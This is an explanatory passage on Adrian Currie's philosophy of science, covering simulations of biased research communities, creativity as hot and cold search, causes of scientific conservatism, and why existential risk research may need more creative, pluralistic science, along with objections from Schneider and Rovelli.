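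After a set number of turns, some scientists switch to whichever strategy has produced more publications. Currie and Avin chose the settings so that the two groups stayed roughly equal in size on a neutral grid.

They first varied the grid, running 50 simulations at each value, mainly to check that the model behaved as intended. Obligates took over when sharp evidence was plentiful or concentrated in one area, and omnivores did better when it was scarce or scattered.

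They then introduced bias by changing what one group needed to publish. On a grid that strongly favoured obligates, omnivores normally died out. Lowering the requirement for omnivores let some survive, although they never reached a quarter of the population. Raising or lowering the requirement for obligates had no clear effect on how much independent evidence the community produced. Currie and Avin tentatively concluded that helping the weaker strategy works better than hindering the stronger one.

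On the grid that suited obligates, favouring omnivores reduced total sharpness by 20% and raised total independence by 124%. On a grid that suited omnivores, favouring obligates reduced independence by 9% and raised sharpness by 48%. Currie and Avin take this to suggest that a community may gain more than it loses by supporting a few researchers who depart from the usual approach.

However, the percentages look good partly because the community started with so little of the scarcer kind of evidence. Currie and Avin also measured both kinds on a scale where 1 is the level on the neutral grid. On this scale, independence in the first case rose only from 0.17 to 0.38, while sharpness fell from 11.37 to 9.08. In the second case the gain and the loss were both 0.15. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the relative value of a unit of each, and Currie and Avin say that the model has no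 non-arbitrary way of combining them.

Bias can also help by focusing a community. A bias towards omnivores on the grid that already suited them raised independence from 1.69 to 2.04 without reducing sharpness. Bias does harm when it suppresses the kind of evidence people need. Currie and Avin's examples include research on the effects of climate change and the safety of new AI technologies, where results from controlled experiments may not hold in messier conditions outside the lab. A community that accepted only sharp evidence might learn little about the cases that matter most.

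Currie and Avin describe the model as a formalised thought experiment, built on assumptions that seem reasonable but are largely untested. Researchers can use it to work out what to look for in real scientific communities. For example, Currie and Avin think researchers could test whether a journal increases diversity more by relaxing its standards for an unusual method than by tightening them for the usual one.

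### Mavericks and creativity

Currie also edited an issue of *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* on creativity and conservatism. Currie (2018) says in *Creativity, conservativeness & the social epistemology of science* that its six papers address "promotion questions" about what shapes a scientific community and what people could change to get more of the qualities they want. *Creativity in Science*, Currie's page for the issue, lists papers by Avin on mavericks and lotteries, Remco Heesen on whether the pursuit of credit encourages mavericks, and Cailin O'Connor on the natural selection of conservative science. Currie's own paper, "Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science", is the fullest statement of his views on the subject.

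He had already presented some of these ideas to a wider audience in an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*. CSER's *Does science need mavericks?* (2017) reproduces the opening, which describes some odd experiments. Charles Darwin tested whether worms could hear a bassoon. Isaac Newton slid a needle between his eye and his skull to see how changing the eye's shape affected his vision. The Comte de Buffon heated balls of iron and other minerals until they glowed, timed by touch how long they took to cool, and calculated from this that the Earth was 75,000 years old. Currie argues that all three were careful investigators who had "licence to be scientific mavericks". Such a licence has to allow for large errors, since Buffon's answer was too low by a factor of about 60,000.

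Currie helped make an episode of the radio programme and podcast *The Naked Scientists* on existential risk and mavericks. The University of Exeter's *The end of the world?* advertised a 2017 symposium in Exeter where he discussed existential risk with the philosophers John Dupré and Sabina Leonelli. On 25 April 2018 he was due to give a public lecture in London, "How Can We Develop a Science of Existential Risk?", for the technology news site The Register. In The Register's announcement, *AI turning on us?*, he repeated the point about incentives and added that people might need to rethink the role of scientists in society.

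Currie continued to study creativity after his Cambridge post ended. From July 2018 to December 2019, he worked with Marta Halina, a Cambridge philosopher of science, on the Creative Intelligence project. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Creative Intelligence* lists a grant of $214,733 and collaborators including the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

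Most research on creativity had been about adult humans, but biologists, psychologists and roboticists also use related ideas, such as curiosity, insight and flexibility. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Creative Intelligence* describes a plan to treat these as different aspects of creativity. The team wanted an account that would let them compare animals with machines without taking humans as the standard. According to UKRI's *A Comparative Psychological Approach to Tiny-C Creativity*, the record of a later Cambridge psychology project, Currie and Halina defined creative intelligence in 2019 as the ability to explore the possible hypotheses about a problem and apply them to a new situation.

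## The argument that existential risk research needs more creative science

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Currie turns the worry he described to CRASSH into a full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Research on existential risk is worth doing well, since even a little knowledge that lowers the chance of extinction is valuable.
2. The subject is so unfamiliar and uncertain that researchers must explore a wide range of ideas to make progress.
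3. Science today mostly rewards people for staying close to familiar ideas.
4. So science is badly adapted to studying existential risk, and people should look for ways to change its incentives.

Currie's argument depends on two claims, one about what existential risk research needs and the other about what science rewards. He states both in terms of "creativity", which he uses in a special sense.

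### Hot and cold search

Currie took the idea from developmental psychology. In 2017, Alison Gopnik and colleagues reported that young children usually solve problems less efficiently than adults, but do better when the answer depends on an unusual pattern. They compared this with a trade-off in artificial intelligence between exploring options and exploiting what already works.

Currie pictures a problem as a space of possible solutions. In a cold search, a researcher works methodically through the solutions close to what they already expect. In a hot search, they leap to distant ones, much as a hot molecule darts about while a cold one moves slowly. For example, most people would continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, because they expect odd numbers. But the sequence could also be 1 followed by the odd primes, which gives 11, or the decimal digits of 359/2645, which gives 2. A hot searcher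 is more willing to try 11 or 2.

Currie calls an agent creative to the extent that they are likely to try solutions distant from their own prior beliefs. An idea can therefore be distant for one researcher and obvious to another. A community is creative to the extent that its members, between them, are likely to explore a wide range of solutions.

This means that cautious people can form a creative community. Suppose a problem has 100 possible solutions, arranged in a line so that similar ones are neighbours. Ten cautious researchers each check their favourite solution and the two nearest solutions on each side. If all ten favour number 50, they check only five solutions between them. If their favourites are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, they check 50 solutions spread along the whole line, though no researcher is more adventurous than before. Conversely, adventurous researchers who lose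 track of what others have tried may learn little as a group.

Currie's real-world example is the dinosaur family tree. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into a bird-hipped group and a lizard-hipped group, and they placed early fossils in one or the other. In 2017, Baron and colleagues re-analysed a wide range of anatomical features and produced a tree with a very different main division. A second team recovered the traditional tree, but Baron's team replied that the support for it was too weak to tell the two trees apart. Currie doesn't take a side. He thinks the field has become more creative either way, because researchers can now pursue hypotheses that the old tree ruled out. Still, a thorough re-analysis of anatomy opened up the field, rather than a risky guess.

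### Is science conservative?

Currie's case that science is conservative builds on work by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) defended the view that today's best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. He argued that modern scientific communities have become worse at finding such rivals, while critics of his view had replied that these communities should be better at it because they are bigger and better connected.

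Before science became a profession in the mid-nineteenth century, most people who did research had other means of support. Once research was a job, scientists' livelihoods depended on what their colleagues thought of their work. After the Second World War, governments increasingly funded specific projects that panels of scientists had approved, so researchers had to convince their peers before they could start. With the growth of large laboratories, junior researchers came to work on a senior scientist's programme, so a senior scientist who pursues an odd idea now also risks the careers of everyone in the lab.

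Stanford has some good evidence of bias in peer review. In one experiment, referees gave higher marks to a paper's methods when its conclusions agreed with the views they were presumed to hold. In another, reviewers preferred fictitious studies of conventional treatments to studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. There is also evidence that young researchers have lost independence. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with PhDs won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. But none of this measures how original the research was, and Stanford accepts that it is hard to weigh these changes against others, such as a more diverse scientific community.

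Later work helps to explain why funders end up with safe projects. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically average reviewers' scores, and novel ideas rarely get consistently high ones. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) modelled a scientific community that can see discoveries but not the effort or risk behind them. The community has to reward success enough to encourage effort and risk-taking, but it also has to protect researchers from bad luck. These aims conflict because the more a scientist's income depends on results, the riskier it is to try something that will probably fail.

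Among the other causes Currie gives is the crowded job market. He cites a 2017 *Nature* editorial, according to which three quarters of more than 5,000 early-career scientists wanted a career in science, although only three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post. He expects people in that position to choose safe projects. *Risky Business* (Musser 2026), a report on recent research into scientific risk-taking, provides some support for this. One study followed 13,000 American academics and found that after getting tenure, those in fields such as mathematics and economics published less and branched out more. But Musser also quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom on a student who had decided to gamble because the odds of getting a job were so bad.

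Currie also blames the boundaries between disciplines. The best journals in a discipline mostly publish work on its core questions, so interdisciplinary papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and do less for a career. Evidence that crossing these boundaries hurts careers has grown since Currie wrote. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants who change field are at a disadvantage even in admission to doctoral programmes, though a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage.

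However, those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. So the penalty may partly reflect how hard it is to learn a new field, and removing it might not produce many more breakthroughs.

Another cause Currie gives is the reputation trap, an idea he takes from Huw Price, one of CSER's founders. A respected scientist can lose their reputation just by taking a disreputable idea seriously, which discourages others from looking at it. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price recalls that people thought the plans for CSER "a bit flakey". The centre's 2017 workshop on risk and the culture of science, where Currie presented his paper, included speakers with experience of controversial fields such as geoengineering and cold fusion. Such cases are evidence that scientists fear for their reputations, but they don't establish how many good ideas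 scientists have neglected as a result.

The last cause on Currie's list comes from a simulation in the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019). She modelled 100 laboratories, each either conservative or risk-taking. Conservative labs succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking labs succeed less often, and many never do, but each success earns between 2 and 20 units. In every round, an old lab closes and a student from a successful lab opens a new one.

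Risk-taking did better than its average returns would suggest. In one set of runs, the two kinds of lab took over equally often when a risky project earned 0.5 units on average and a conservative one 0.8. A few risk-taking labs were so successful that their students founded many of the new ones. Fiercer competition helped risk-takers further, because only the top labs had successors. Conservatism tended to win when students couldn't inherit their supervisor's success. A student can learn from a supervisor how to document newts, but Einstein's students couldn't count on repeating his discoveries.

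Currie thinks cautious success is probably easier to pass on. But O'Connor offers the model only as a possible explanation of conservatism, not as evidence that labs work this way. The model also complicates Currie's point about the job market. Competition may make individual scientists more cautious while favouring the labs that take risks, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

Currie calls his list of causes of conservatism in science "undoubtedly speculative, surely incomplete". The evidence is strongest for peer review and disciplinary boundaries, and weakest for reputation traps and competition between labs. Reform may not remove every cause. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, argues that some may be inherent in research itself.

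Artificial intelligence may now also be making the scientific community less creative, in Currie's sense, even as it helps individual scientists. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) is a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but their work as a whole concentrated on areas that were already rich in data.

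### What makes existential risk hard to study

Even if science is conservative, Currie doesn't think that is always a problem, since a cold search is often the best way to make progress. He gives four reasons why existential risk is different.

Many existential catastrophes would be unprecedented. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for about 100,000 years, which is some reason to expect to survive them for the next century. Humans have no such track record with new technologies.

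The systems involved are also "wild", a term Currie developed with Kirsten Walsh. The parts of a wild system depend on each other so heavily that researchers can't easily work out what each one does, and outside shocks keep disturbing the system. In Currie's example, an extreme solar flare would knock out every satellite and temporarily remove the ozone layer. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to understand trade, transport, health and politics, and how a failure in one would affect the rest.

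Researchers are unsure how likely the known dangers are, and they may have missed others altogether.

Finally, human extinction attracts public attention, and a young field will get many things wrong. Policymakers might overreact to an early result, or lose faith after several false alarms. Currie also cites an argument that people tend to neglect very rare disasters, because they find them hard to imagine and feel less concern as the number of victims grows.

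Some of these difficulties support Currie's conclusion better than others. Not knowing which risks exist is a good reason to search widely. Public attention is a reason to communicate carefully, and it might even count against wild ideas, since wilder ideas can do more damage when newspapers report them.

Currie argues partly by comparing existential risk research with other sciences. In 1985, the biologist Michael Soulé called conservation biology a "crisis discipline" and compared it with cancer research. People in a crisis discipline share a goal, such as saving species, and draw on anyone who can help, from ecologists to vets and land managers. They also have to give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence. Currie thinks existential risk research is similar. He also compares it with palaeontology, where researchers have coped with scarce evidence by speculating freely and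 being "methodological omnivores", who use whatever methods help.

The comparison with conservation biology is a better argument for a varied community than for adventurous individuals. A funder could get a wide search by funding many cautious specialists with different starting points, as in the example of the 100 solutions. The comparison with palaeontology supports speculation up to a point, but an unprecedented catastrophe has left no traces to check guesses against.

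### Well-adapted and well-ordered science

Currie calls a scientific community well adapted to the extent that its incentives promote the results people want, given its epistemic situation. He contrasts this with the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of well-ordered science, in which people choose what to research by weighing informed preferences against each programme's efficiency, financial cost and ethical drawbacks.

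Science could be well ordered but badly adapted. Suppose that after careful deliberation a country decides to study how an engineered pandemic might interact with a collapse in food supplies. If universities still promote researchers for papers in their own discipline, few good people will want to do the work, and it will go slowly. Currie argues that efficiency and cost depend partly on how people organise science, so they aren't fixed inputs to the deliberation.

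Currie mentions a few reforms already under way, such as the journal *PLOS ONE*'s policy of publishing any methodologically sound result and the US National Science Foundation's grants for "transformative" research. Stanford was sceptical about the foundation's efforts because it mostly asked the same kind of panel to be bolder. Musser's report contains a similar warning from Bergstrom, who noticed the European Research Council boasting that 80% of the projects in a high-risk programme had produced major advances. A success rate that high, if accurate, means the projects can't have been very risky.

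Currie leaves the choice of reforms to later research. He adds that any trial of a reform would put individual scientists' livelihoods at risk, so it should include safety nets.

### Schneider's objection

The philosopher Mike Schneider responded to Currie in "Creativity in the Social Epistemology of Science" (*Philosophy of Science*, 2021). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Schneider argues that remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli raise doubts about how widely Currie's account of creativity applies.

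Rovelli (2018), in *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics*, complained that theoretical physics had been relatively sterile for decades. He suspected that this was partly because physicists had adopted a "why not?" attitude, the view that any idea deserves study if nobody has yet shown it to be false. Rovelli thinks arbitrary jumps to new ideas never work, because there are too many possibilities to hit on a good one by chance, and because people are less imaginative than they suppose.

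Rovelli thinks new data, or contradictions inside successful theories, forced physicists into the radical ideas that worked. Johannes Kepler used ellipses as an approximation for the motion of Mars and was astonished that they fitted better than his own model. Einstein reached relativity by keeping an old principle, that velocity is relative, when others were ready to give it up.

This is awkward for Currie because his definition counts only how far or how widely people search. By that definition, physicists who pursue any idea that nobody has refuted should count as very creative, yet on Rovelli's account they have achieved little. Einstein reached a revolutionary result by being conservative about velocity. If Rovelli is right, making a science more creative in Currie's sense could make it worse. Schneider concludes that philosophers don't yet have a good understanding of how creativity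 and conservatism affect the health of a science.

Currie had already admitted part of the problem. He wrote in the paper that the account doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one, and that it leaves out the ingenuity of people with a trained sense of which strange ideas might work. He suggested that looking at how researchers update their beliefs might help, but didn't develop the idea.

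Currie could also reply that physicists have extremely successful theories whose contradictions can guide them, while people who study existential risk have nothing comparable and so may have to search more widely. This is a reasonable answer to Rovelli's examples, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem that the less researchers know, the harder it is for them to tell a promising speculative idea from a pointless one.

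Another reply draws on Rovelli's own claim that people who think they are speculating widely are mostly rearranging old ideas. If so, the "why not?" physicists weren't searching very far, and their failure doesn't count against hot search. But this also means a community can be wrong about whether its search is hot, which makes Currie's definition hard to apply. Rovelli's evidence is also limited, since he picks a few famous successes and doesn't compare them systematically with failures.

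In a 2023 paper, Currie and Derek Turner returned to the nature of creativity. They argued that evolution has many of the characteristics and much of the value of creativity, although no agent deserves praise for it. Their "product-first" account starts from what a process produces. It might offer a way to tell creative searches from chaotic ones, but only after the results are in, whereas funders have to choose beforehand.

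### Good and bad speculation

In "Science & Speculation" (2021), Currie took up the related question of how to tell useful speculation from harmful speculation. Philosophers had usually defined a speculative hypothesis as one without enough evidence, and Currie's earlier work did much the same. He now defines it by its function, calling a hypothesis speculative when its purpose is to be productive, for instance by opening up new research, helping to design an experiment, showing that something is possible, or connecting separate bodies of knowledge.

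On this view, even a well-supported hypothesis can be speculative if people use it that way. How good a speculation is depends on its purpose and the researchers' epistemic situation. Lack of evidence matters only for some purposes. A hypothesis needs little support if it only has to open up a new area, but more if it connects two bodies of knowledge.

Currie accepts that some complaints about speculation are fair. Besides the harms Turner had pointed out, scientists sometimes present a speculative idea as an established result. In existential risk research, a story about how a cyberattack might lead to a famine could be useful if it helps researchers identify weak points to study, even if it is unlikely to come true. But it does harm if a government reads it as a forecast. Currie thinks scientists need clearer standards for speculation, but he doesn't propose any in detail.

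### Later use of the argument

*Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* (2019) calls in its abstract for research that is "multidisciplinary, pluralistic, and opportunistic". Open Book Publishers reprinted the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* on 3 September 2024. A group of researchers made a similar demand in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. They want the existential risk community to be "well adapted to its purposes", and they accept that it doesn't yet have the variety of methods and perspectives it needs.

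According to an abstract on PhilArchive, the philosophers Jingyi Wu and O'Connor pointed out in 2023 that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. This could be a serious problem for a crisis discipline, whose members may have to act soon.

It is still uncertain how well Currie's diagnosis fits existential risk research itself. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) observed in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that the field had grown considerably over two decades but had itself been little studied. Most of the evidence about conservatism comes from other sciences and from large public funders. A private foundation that wanted unusual work paid for Currie's own post at CSER, so the usual pressures may have been weaker there.
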